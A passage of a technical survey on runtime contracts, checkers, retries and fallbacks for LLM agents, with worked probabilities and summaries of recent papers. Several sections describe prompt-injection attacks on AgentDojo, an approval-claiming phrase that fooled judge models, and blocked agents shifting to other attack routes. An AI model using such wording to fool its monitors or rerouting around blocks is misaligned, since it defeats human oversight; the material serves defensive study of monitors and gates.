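| Freshness | The measurement is at most 0.2 seconds old | A limit of 0.2 seconds is short enough |
| Vocabulary | The model and planner use the same list | The model still applies each label to the same things |

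Schuler therefore separates properties that a monitor can check directly from those that need statistical tests or historical data. If the camera model misses a pedestrian, no boundary object reaches the planner, so the monitor has nothing to check. Only tests against scenes with known contents can measure how often this happens.

Versioned bundles are meant to make changes easier to test. Suppose a company's assistant needs a manager's approval for refunds over $100, and the company lowers the limit to $50. If the limit is in a prompt, the developers have to retest the model's behaviour. With a seam contract, they publish a new version of the bundle, test the decisions made at that connection, and can restore the old version if something goes wrong. The trace shows which limit applied to a particular refund.

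Replacing the model is harder because a new camera model may produce objects with the same fields but miss twice as many pedestrians at night. Every object would still meet the contract, so testing only the connection would not reveal the problem. Schuler acknowledges that an unchanged schema does not justify limiting the tests when the model's behaviour may have changed.

Seam contracts have no evaluation results yet. As of July 2026, Schuler had defined the concept but had not built seamKIT, the software for writing and monitoring the contracts. He plans to test it on a simulated camera-and-planner system and on a company assistant that uses a language model. The tests will measure how many violations the monitors detect, how much delay they add, and how many faults escape when developers retest only the parts that the contract identifies. They will also compare seam contracts with ordinary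 schemas and hand-written checks. This comparison is essential because developers can already put a timestamp in a schema and compare it with the clock.

Too few seams leave important assumptions unstated, while too many add work and delay. Schuler and colleagues also note that training a system as a single unit can improve performance, because the parts can adapt to one another in ways that a fixed interface would prevent. They suggest placing seams where easier testing and replacement justify the possible loss in performance.

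### When to retry and when to fall back

SymbolicAI lets the developer set the number of retries, and a seam contract lets the developer configure the fallback. Choosing between them depends on why the component failed. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.2, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that 10% of inputs always fail and the others fail one time in nine. The failure rate on the first attempt is the same, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, but after three attempts it is

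```
0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101
```

or about 10.1%. Retries have little effect on that figure after the second attempt:

| Attempts | Failures per 1,000 inputs if independent | Failures if 10% of inputs always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |

Developers can log how often retries fail to tell whether failures are independent or some inputs always fail. In the first case, 20% of second attempts would fail. In the second, 56% of second attempts and 91% of third attempts would fail.

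Published results suggest that repeated failures can be common. When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 nano with validation feedback, 14% of first attempts failed. If every attempt had failed independently at that rate, the failure rate after five attempts would have been below 0.01%, but it was about 6%.

Retries also give bad outputs more chances to get past an imperfect checker. If the checker passes 10% of bad outputs and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three bad outputs gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With five, it is 41%. The developer has to estimate the 10% by testing the checker on labelled outputs.

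Combining this checker with the inputs that sometimes or always fail gives the following results. They assume that the checker never rejects a good output:

| Attempts allowed | Correct outputs | Bad outputs accepted | Sent to fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 20 | 180 |
| 2 | 880 | 30 | 90 |
| 3 | 888 | 38 | 74 |

The second attempt adds 80 correct outputs and 10 bad ones. It is worthwhile unless the harm from accepting a bad output is more than eight times the benefit of using a correct one instead of the fallback. The third attempt adds about eight of each, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is no greater than the benefit. A fourth would add about seven bad outputs and fewer than one correct one.

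One retry is therefore a reasonable starting point when there is enough time left and the failure may be random, such as a dropped connection or an odd choice of words. It is also reasonable when the error message contains information the model didn't have before. More retries are easier to justify if ordinary code can check the whole requirement, because they then take more time but don't let more bad outputs through.

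The program should use the fallback immediately if the input lacks the necessary information, as with the empty list of documents. It should also use the fallback if a retry produces the same violation or another attempt would exceed the time limit. If a camera measurement is outdated, the program needs a new image, because rerunning the model on the old one would still give an outdated measurement.

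A retry should repeat only steps that are safe to repeat. SymbolicAI repairs an output by prompting the model for a new one without running `act` again, but a caller that retries the whole operation runs `act` a second time. In the documentation's example, the second run only adds another log entry. If `act` had issued a refund, the customer would receive the money twice.

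## Checking free text with a known error rate

The retry calculation assumed a checker that passes 10% of bad outputs and never rejects a good one. A checker that judges the meaning of text usually passes some bad outputs and rejects some good ones. For example, it may pass a reply that promises a refund the company does not offer, and block a harmless reply that only mentions refunds. The support desk can still use such a checker in its output contract if it knows how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

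### Splitting the demand into checkable statements

"The reply must be accurate and helpful" is too vague to check. Suppose a model drafts a reply to a customer who asks when a refund will arrive. The desk can replace the vague demand with separate statements:

| Statement | Check |
|---|---|
| The order number belongs to this customer | Look it up in the order records |
| The refund amount is right | Compare it with the payment system |
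| Every link leads to the company's own site | Compare it with a list of addresses |
| The reply promises nothing beyond the refund policy | Semantic check against the policy |
| The reply answers the customer's question | Semantic check against the email |

A semantic check tests what a text means, and another model usually performs it. Ordinary code can check the order number, the amount and the links exactly, especially if the model returns them in typed fields and the program inserts them into the text. This leaves less for the semantic check to cover.

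A plan can be split in the same way. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A counter can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, and a yes-or-no flag can stop all messages after the user withdraws permission. But a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients needs a fallible judge, because code can check the recipient but not whether the message contains personal information. Keeping the exact checks separate limits what an attacker can do, since wording that fools the judge has no effect on the counter.

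A gate that decides before each action cannot enforce some rules, even with perfect information about the present. Ray proves this for the rule "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment". When the agent proposes the payment, the confirmation has not happened yet, and the gate cannot reverse the payment later.

### Why most blocked replies can be good

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafted replies are bad. The checker catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 8% of the good ones:

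| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | 874 | 879 |
| Blocked | 45 | 76 | 121 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The check reduces the share of the desk's sent replies that are bad from 5% to about 0.6%. Yet 63% of the replies it blocks are good. Good replies outnumber bad ones 19 to 1, so the check's small error rate on good replies makes it block more good replies than bad ones.

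If the desk switches to a better model that writes only five bad replies in 1,000, the same checker blocks about 84 replies, of which about 80 (95%) are false alarms.

### When to fall back

Let p be the probability that an output is bad, L the loss from using a bad output, and c the cost of the fallback. Using the output costs p × L on average, and falling back costs c either way. The program should therefore fall back when p × L is greater than c, or

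```
p > c / L
```

If sending a bad reply is 20 times as bad as passing a reply to a member of staff, the threshold is a 1/20, or 5%, chance that the reply is bad. Ray traces this kind of decision, in which a classifier may decline to answer, to a 1970 paper by Chow.

The rule also shows when a checker is worth having. With the same costs and error rates, the total cost per 1,000 replies is:

| Bad replies in 1,000 | Send everything | Use the checker | Always fall back |
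|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 86 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 221 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 1,490 | 1,000 |

If two in 1,000 replies are bad, a reply the checker blocks has only a 2% chance of being bad, which is below the threshold, so the desk should send it anyway. If 500 in 1,000 are bad, a reply the checker accepts still has a 10% chance of being bad, which is above the threshold, so the desk should send no replies. This checker saves money only if between about five and 326 replies in 1,000 are bad.

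The desk needs a probability to apply the rule, but a judge's risk score may not be calibrated. The desk has to use labelled examples to estimate how often replies with a given score are bad.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes that each policy return a probability of this kind. The policy function takes as input the agent's identity, its past actions, its proposed next action and the state of the organization. It needs the past actions because reading a database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but reading confidential records and then emailing an outsider may be a leak. The organization weighs completed tasks against the expected harm from violations. A policy can request human approval, among other responses. The proposal is conceptual, and no experiments test how well these probabilities can be estimated.

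The threshold depends on both the fallback and the harm. If deleting one doubtful sentence loses only 0.2, the desk should delete any sentence with more than a 1% chance of causing a loss of 20. A program that can remove part of an answer has a fallback that loses less than rejecting all of it.

### Removing the claims that might be false

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, built a graded fallback of this kind. Their method removes an answer's least certain claims and keeps the rest. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to turn any score into a guaranteed error rate:

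1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a confidence score. One version generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many support the claim.
3. People label the claims in n example answers as true or false. For each example, the program finds the safe cutoff, which is the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims above it.
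4. The program sorts the n safe cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the user will accept.
5. In each new answer, the program removes every claim that does not score above this cutoff. A language model then joins the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose an example answer has claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and only the claim with 0.60 is false. Its safe cutoff is 0.60, which also removes the true claim that scored 0.40. With 99 examples and an accepted error rate of 10%, the program uses the 90th of the 99 safe cutoffs. The guarantee is:

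```
P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α
```

The guarantee holds if the new answer is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change the probability of any result. The new answer's safe cutoff is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the chosen cutoff. This argument doesn't require good scores, but poor scores raise the cutoff, so the program removes more true claims to reach the same error rate.

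The guarantee holds on average over questions and over possible sets of examples. Answers about rarely discussed products may be wrong far more than 10% of the time if answers about common products are wrong less often. The error rate also varies more from one set of examples to another when the sets are small. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time, the share of fully true answers varied around the target with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

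They tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims by hand. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 30% to 80%, and the method kept about half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share from 78% to 93%. In mathematics, removing about a tenth of the steps raised it by about 15 percentage points. For one biography, the method removed every claim, and the reader got a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine.

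### How much of the answer survives

Later tests on larger datasets found that the original method can remove nearly everything. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, compared it with a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues, whose cutoff varies with the question, and with their own method, MACI. On medical questions, the methods kept the following shares of claims:

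| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one cutoff | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Cutoff varies with the question | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| MACI | 71% | 50% | 30% |

All three came within about a percentage point of the target, so they differ in how much text they kept. The data differ from Mohri and Hashimoto's, which may explain part of the fall from about half. Noh and colleagues also blame the way the original method sets its cutoff. An answer's safe cutoff depends only on its highest-scoring false claim, so one confident mistake can push that cutoff high enough to remove nearly every claim.

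MACI estimates the probability that all the claims it keeps are true. It sorts the claims from most to least likely to be true, then multiplies their estimated probabilities in turn. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 and 0.52. With a calibrated cutoff of 0.80, MACI keeps the first three claims. The estimates for individual claims come from a weighted combination of three language models.

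MACI also calibrates a separate cutoff for each group of questions. At the 80% target, the original method reached 84% on the medical answers with the lowest risk of false claims but 73% on those with the highest risk. MACI reached 79% and 80% on the same two groups. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) likewise replaces the single cutoff with one that varies with features of the input, and reports better reliability within subgroups. Calibrating separate cutoffs requires labelled examples from every group, and a group with few examples gets a more cautious cutoff.

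Filtering can leave an answer that no longer makes sense, even if most of its claims remain. "The refund excludes postage" is unclear if the filter has removed the sentence that says which refund. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that a language model can make the remaining text read smoothly but may add new false claims. It proposes calibrating how the model samples its answers instead of filtering them afterwards. For reasoning, *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. A simpler precaution is to show the remaining claims as a list, because the original guarantee assumes that joining them adds and removes nothing.

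### Empty answers that satisfy the contract

An answer that makes no claims satisfies a contract that only prohibits false claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in systems that give the model reference documents to answer from. They proposed several measures of what is left after filtering.

Suppose the target is 90%, and filtering leaves 400 of 1,000 answers empty. Of the other 600, 510 contain only true claims, and 360 contain enough correct information to answer the question. Before filtering, 800 answers contained enough correct information, including all of those 360.

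| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality, with empty answers counted as true | (400 + 510) / 1,000 | 91% |
| Non-empty answers | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Factuality of the non-empty answers | 510 / 600 | 85% |
| Answers with enough correct information | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |
| Useful answers that stayed useful | 360 / 800 | 45% |

The system meets its 90% target, but when it returns an actual answer, the chance that all of it is true is only 85%. Fewer than half of the originally useful answers remain useful. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty results in their experiments on biographies, mathematics and search questions.

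The support desk has the same problem with the reply "Thank you for contacting us", which is true and breaks no policy. Its contract must therefore require that the reply answer the customer's question. If the filter removes the claim that answers it, the program should treat the result as a contract violation and pass the email to a person.

### When the calibration no longer fits

Something as ordinary as a change of model can break exchangeability. Chen and colleagues calibrated the cutoff on claims that GPT-4 had written, then used it to filter answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Factuality could fall below the target, and the drop was large in mathematics. Some scoring methods kept factuality above the target but removed many more true claims, and they did not consistently keep this advantage with other small models.

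In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the calibration examples restored it, but far more answers were empty. The scorers could not separate false claims from true ones, so removing the false ones meant removing nearly everything. Underestimating how many false claims to expect left factuality well below the target.

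A change in the questions has a similar effect. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easy medical questions and tested it on hard ones. With an 80% target, it reached only 65% to 77% across three groups. Resampling the examples to resemble the new questions moved the range to between 75% and 84%, although one group did slightly worse than before.

A model's scores can change when its settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the system would be under other settings. The support desk should therefore store the settings with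 the cutoff and recalibrate when the model or its settings change.

### The frontier between false blocks and misses

Removing a sentence works for a summary, but an agent about to transfer money has to either make the whole payment or withhold it. Ray studies gates that use a judge's score to decide whether to allow such an action. A miss is a violation that the gate allows, and a false block is a permitted action that it stops.

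Blocking at a lower score reduces misses but increases false blocks. Each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and these points form a frontier. Ray shows that if the gate does not influence its inputs, no rule, wrapper or combination of rules that uses the same information can do better than this frontier. Improving on it requires better information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or a web page.

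The designer can choose a point on the frontier by calibrating on examples of violations. If the gate may miss at most a share δ of violations, and the designer has n examples, the gate blocks everything that scores at or above

```
the example score in position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down, counting from the lowest
```

If this position is zero, the gate has to block every action. With 18 examples and a limit of 5%, the position is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero. A nineteenth example raises it to one, and the gate can then allow actions that score below the lowest-scoring violation. The certificate limits only misses, not false blocks, so a gate that blocks every action satisfies it.

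Longer tasks need far more labelled examples. To keep the chance of any violation in a ten-step task below 5%, the simplest method allows a miss rate of 0.5% at each step. Calibrating to that rate requires at least 199 labelled violations. If 5% of the agent's outputs are bad, someone would have to label about 4,000 outputs to find that many. Calibrating on complete tasks avoids dividing the limit by the number of steps, but it requires labelled tasks that resemble those the agent will perform.

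Ray tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Girrens and Wang tested SPA. Given one of each at random, the judges scored the attacker's goal higher 66% to 86% of the time, and larger models were not consistently better. Only half of the 35 attacks were available for calibration, so every judge had to block everything to meet the 5% limit.

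With a 10% limit on missed attacks, a gate using the Gemma 2 9B model missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. With a 20% limit, it missed 14%, though the sample had so few attacks that the true rate could have been as high as 26%. The judges saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation, which made their task harder. On a separate set of 60 tool calls that Ray put together, a 7B judge stayed within the 10% limit while blocking 3% of permitted calls. The desk therefore has to measure on its own cases what share of legitimate requests a gate blocks at a given miss rate.

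### Blocking changes what the agent does next

The frontier is based on the assumption that the gate does not affect later proposals, but a blocked agent usually tries something else. Ray illustrates this with a model of an agent that gets a second attempt. The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high risk score, and 80% of those are violations. The other 60% get low scores, and 20% of those are violations. Without a gate, 44% of runs end in a violation.

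Suppose the gate blocks only high-scoring proposals. If the agent stopped after a block, the violation rate would fall to 12%. In Ray's model, however, the agent makes a second proposal, which the judge scores as low-risk but which is a violation 60% of the time. The gate allows it, which adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percentage points, so 36% of runs still end in a violation. If the blocked proposal had scored low instead, a second proposal with the same low score would have only a 2% chance of being a violation.

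A gate can distinguish these cases only if it keeps a record of what it blocked. When violations must stay below 5% of runs, the best gate with a full record blocks an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed thresholds. Developers need to run the agent with the gate in place to see this problem, because logs from an agent without a gate contain no second attempts.

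Ray did this with a small agent, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 949 attacked tasks for each setting:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, blocks scores of 0.7 or more | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, blocks scores of 0.5 or more | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The 3B judge stopped most attacks by stopping most actions. In the simulated workplace tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge had no statistically significant effect on attacks. Since the judges used different thresholds, the results do not mean that the smaller model is the better judge.

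When Ray repeated 389 of the tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate and five succeeded only with it. Those five could be due to chance, because the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs of the same tasks. Ray takes them as proof that blocking can divert an agent into a different attack, but they are weaker evidence than that. The two-attempt model shows more clearly why the effect is possible, though real agents may respond to a block differently.

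### How far to trust a model as a judge

An attacker can also add text to mislead the judge. Ray added to each of the 35 attackers' goals a 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rates of eight of 11 judges rose significantly, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 23% to 80%. Two Claude 4.5 models missed fewer violations, although the difference could be due to chance. Calibrating on ordinary violations does not protect against this attack, because the attacker chooses wording that was not among the calibration examples.

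Telling a judge where an instruction came from can help, if the judge can use that information. Ray showed judges pairs of identical tool calls in which the only difference was whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A 7B model gave the unauthorized, tool-output version the higher score in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3B model did so in 56% and a 0.5B model in 50%, which is the result expected from a judge that ignores the source.

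A checker does not always have to be a large model. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models, which decide whether a document supports a statement, matched or beat language models at scoring claims. They report that the small models used more than 100 times less computation. Their estimates for the same amount of text imply about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b, but some of their setups score each claim five times, which could explain the difference. When language models did the scoring, asking for a number worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging several scores helped. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help.

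The judge may also share the mistakes of the model it checks. Suppose 20 of the support desk's 50 bad replies quote an old refund policy that both models learned in training. If the judge passes all 20 and still catches 90% of the other 30, the desk sends 23 bad replies instead of 5. The judge could still catch 90% of the errors developers invented to test it.

The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Noh and colleagues found that different language models flagged very different sets of false claims, which is why combining them helped. In Ray's study, however, judges from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the correct labels. This may reflect shared blind spots, but the judges were rating how risky an instruction looked, while the labels recorded whether it came from an attacker, and some attackers' goals look harmless. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b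 was a better judge of its own answers than Qwen3-8B was. So although agents built on the same model tend to fail together, using a different model is no improvement if it is a worse judge.

For the same reason, the benefit of adding a second judge and blocking any reply that either one flags is uncertain. If each judge misses 10% of bad replies and flags 8% of good ones, the pair may miss from 0% to 10% of bad replies and block from 8% to 16% of good ones. If their errors are independent, the pair will miss 1% and block about 15%. If their errors are identical, the pair will perform the same as one judge but cost more to run.

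To find errors that both models make, the desk has to label replies that the checker accepted, because those include every bad reply it missed. In the original example, a random sample of 200 accepted replies would contain about one bad reply, or about five if both models had learned the old refund policy.

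## Contracts for whole runs and for components used together

An agent can break a rule even when each of its outputs is valid. Suppose the support desk's agent may refund up to $42, but only after a policy check has approved the refund. A request to pay $40 has the right form and a permitted amount, so a contract on that one output accepts it even if the agent skipped the policy check. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give four rules of this kind:

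| Rule | Run that breaks it |
|---|---|
| A refund needs an earlier policy check | Refund, then check |
| Nobody may edit a file after its money-laundering check | Check, then edit |
| At most two transfers | Three transfers |
| After reading untrusted text, the agent needs confirmation before it sends anything | Read, then send |

Every call in these runs could also appear in a run that follows the rules, so a program that checks one call at a time misses all four violations, however strict its value sets are.

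### A refund rule over a sequence of calls

An assume-guarantee contract has an assumption A, which is what the component's surroundings must provide, and a guarantee G, which is what the component must do in return. A run satisfies the contract if G is true or A is false. For the refund agent, A might be that the policy service supplies valid authorization data, and G that the agent stays within the authorized limit. Like Meyer's preconditions and postconditions, A and G show which side is at fault, but they can cover a whole run.

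Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which writes both parts as formulas. The formulas combine tests that code can decide, such as whether the agent called a tool or how large an argument is, with words for time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In their refund example, A is always true, and G is roughly:

```
no refund until an approval
always: a refund is at most $42
```

ContrAgent keeps track of what each formula still requires and updates it at every call, so a check takes no longer late in a run than early on. Each contract has one of three statuses. It is ACTIVE while neither part has permanently failed, FAIL once the agent has permanently broken G, and IDLE once A has permanently failed, because the contract then no longer applies. ContrAgent works out the new status before the tool runs:

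| Proposed call | Status if the call ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | ACTIVE | Runs |
| Refund $30 | FAIL (no approval yet) | Blocked |
| Approve under the policy | ACTIVE | Runs |
| Refund $50 | FAIL (over the limit) | Blocked |
| Refund $40 | ACTIVE | Runs |

ContrAgent removes a blocked call from its record, so the contract stays ACTIVE and the agent can continue. The agent receives a message that names the contract and, where possible, the step it should take first. A contract can also redirect the call to a safe alternative or escalate it to a person.

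Under this formula, one approval covers every later refund, so the agent could pay $40 again and again unless another rule limits the number of refunds. "Until" also requires an approval eventually, so a conversation in which nobody wants a refund ends in FAIL. Adding "or there is never a refund" fixes this. A monitor can't find such mistakes. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which proves guarantees for a similar monitor, notes that the monitor enforces the contract as written, including any errors in the policy.

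Some rules require a later action, such as a confirmation after every refund. Ray proved that a gate cannot enforce this rule, and the proof also applies to ContrAgent. The contract stays ACTIVE after the refund because the confirmation may still come. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any required actions it hasn't taken, and the status becomes FAIL if the agent does nothing. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

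### How well ContrAgent enforced procedures

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some tasks were permitted under the procedure and others were forbidden:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
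| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Prompting also did badly on long procedures. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks when there were one or two rules, but 18% when there were ten or more.

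This test suits ContrAgent because SOPBench supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions, which Xiao and colleagues could compile directly. For a company's written policy, ContrAgent would first need to translate the text into formulas, using a language model and human review. Even on SOPBench, the contracts caught only about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs that Xiao and colleagues replayed from recordings of other models. Judging more accurately whether the final action had succeeded would have added only 0.3 percentage points, so the remaining misses came mainly from rules that the contracts did not cover.

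On recorded AgentDojo attacks against 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The monitor could look up each task's legitimate recipients in the benchmark, but a company would have to supply that list. The replay also counted an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, although a live agent might have tried another route. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and the rest used only legitimate values.

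Contracts over whole runs can also reveal rule violations in runs that complete the task. In τ²-bench, another customer-service test, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the field. When runs that broke a rule were not counted, this fell to zero in every field. Most of the drop came from a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the rates were 59%, 26% and 19%. A count of violations is therefore hard to interpret until someone weighs how much each rule matters.

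### Rules that an agent may break for a while

ContrAgent gives every rule the same force, but *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard rules, which the agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly. A ban on revealing personal data would be a hard rule, and a requirement to keep a professional tone would be a soft one. The contract has preconditions for the start of a run, invariants for every state, and governance constraints, such as a spending limit, for every action. If the agent breaks a soft rule, the contract's recovery mechanism gives corrective actions or, if it has none, hands the problem to a person or a supervising program.

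An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" the contract if two statements each hold with probability at least p:

1. The agent breaks no hard rule during the run.
2. Whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the support desk has ten soft rules, with δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If the agent breaks two at once, it has three steps to get back to breaking only one. But it may break one soft rule for the entire run, because the contract only requires it to follow nine of the ten.

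Bhardwaj's example shows how much recovery could help. If an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, independently, it gets through the whole run without a violation only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6% of the time. If recovery corrects 95% of violations, the chance that none remains uncorrected is at least

```
1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%
```

The second percentage, unlike the first, includes runs in which the agent broke rules and then recovered. Including them is reasonable when the lapse was in tone, but not when the agent revealed a customer's address in an email, because that can't be undone.

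Bhardwaj tested AgentAssert, a library that enforces these contracts, in 1,980 sessions with seven models. It added less than 10 milliseconds per action and detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This is evidence that the monitor detects violations, but not that contracts improved the agents' behavior, because an agent without a monitor cannot report violations. Compliance with hard rules, which allow no exceptions, ranged from 88% to 100%. Recovery succeeded between 17% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. At 17%, the run in the example would end with every violation corrected about 43% of the time.

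### Chains and fallbacks

Bhardwaj also gives conditions under which two agents can work in sequence. The first agent's output must meet the second's preconditions, even after a recovery, and the first agent must not do anything the second agent's rules forbid. If their failures are also independent, the probability that both satisfy their contracts is at least the probability that the first does, times the probability that the second does, times the probability of a sound handoff. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the independence assumption, which the first paper had left untested.

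For a chain of reliable components, the assumption barely matters. Suppose five components each violate their contract 2% of the time. If they fail independently, all five hold with probability 0.98⁵ = 90.4%. With no assumption about dependence, the worst case is that no two failures ever fall in the same run, which gives 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 90%. If all the failures coincide, the figure rises to 98%. In general, for m components that hold with probabilities p1 to pm,

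```
max(0, p1 + ... + pm − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ smallest p
```

A fallback is very different, because it helps only when the main component fails and the fallback does not. If each fails 2% of the time independently, both fail in 0.02² = 0.04% of runs. If they always fail together, both fail in 2%, which is 50 times as many, and the fallback achieves nothing. When both have the same failure rate f,

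```
P(both fail) = f² + φ × f × (1 − f)
```

where φ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that always coincide. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured values of φ between 0.58 and 0.92. With f = 2%, those values give:

| Relation between the failures | Both fail, per 10,000 runs | Failures that the fallback corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 196 of 200 |
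| φ = 0.58 | 118 | 82 of 200 |
| φ = 0.92 | 184 | 16 of 200 |
| Always together | 200 | None |

The table is only an illustration, because the agents in the study failed much more often than 2% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, agents running the same model satisfy their contracts only 61% of the time. Correlation can change with the failure rate, so a designer still has to measure how often the main component and its fallback fail together.

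The main experiment divided its 18,000 handoff missions into three equal groups. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second agent ran the same model in one group, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B) in another, and a model from a different company (Gemma 3 12B) in the third. Ordinary code scored their work on retail and financial tasks. Changing the second agent's model reduced shared failures, but choosing one from another company brought no significant further reduction. A second model from the same family may therefore be a better fallback than a second copy of the same model, but at the correlations in the table it would still leave many failures uncorrected.

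There is good evidence that agents of this kind fail together when they share a model. Bhardwaj and colleagues published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the main results, and reported that their prediction about companies had failed. However, the models were small, and in a handoff the first agent's mistake can cause the second's. In two smaller experiments, agents worked in parallel or voted, which is closer to how a fallback works. Changing the model also reduced the dependence between their failures, but the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

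### A limit from measured overlaps

For five components at 98%, the lower bound that doesn't assume independence is close to the estimate that does, but the bound can be useless for weaker components. With four components at 75%, assuming independence gives 0.75⁴ ≈ 32%, while the lower bound is 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. Without more information, the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 0% to 75%.

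Measuring how often components succeed together narrows that range. Suppose each of three agents succeeds 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All the runs in which the first agent succeeds with the second, or with the third, lie within the 60% in which the first succeeds. Adding the two pairs counts the runs in which all three succeed twice, so

```
P(all three) ≥ 0.465 + 0.465 − 0.60 = 33%
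```

The separate success rates alone would give a lower limit of zero. For more components, Bhardwaj and colleagues use a program to find the lowest chance that all components succeed under any joint distribution that fits the measurements. The program also allows for sampling error. In one experiment with four agents and 717 missions, measurements of single agents and pairs guaranteed at least a 24.6% chance that all four would succeed. Adding measurements of groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%.

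A common alternative is to fit a statistical model of the dependence. In the three-agent example, this gives 39%, although 33% fits the same measurements equally well. More data would make the 39% look more precise without showing whether it is right. If the desk can run the whole chain, it can avoid this problem by counting the runs in which everything succeeded. Any such limit applies only to the models, tasks and arrangement that produced the data, so the desk would need to measure again after replacing a model.

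### The requirement for a missing component

These calculations take each component's contract as given. But a component can satisfy its own contract and still make another component fail, if its contract leaves out something its neighbour needs. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, calculate the missing component's contract from the others. Write A and G for the system's assumption and guarantee, and a_i and g_i for those of each neighbour. The new component then gets this contract, called the quotient:

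```
may assume:   A, and for each neighbour, g_i whenever a_i holds
must ensure:  G, and every a_i
```

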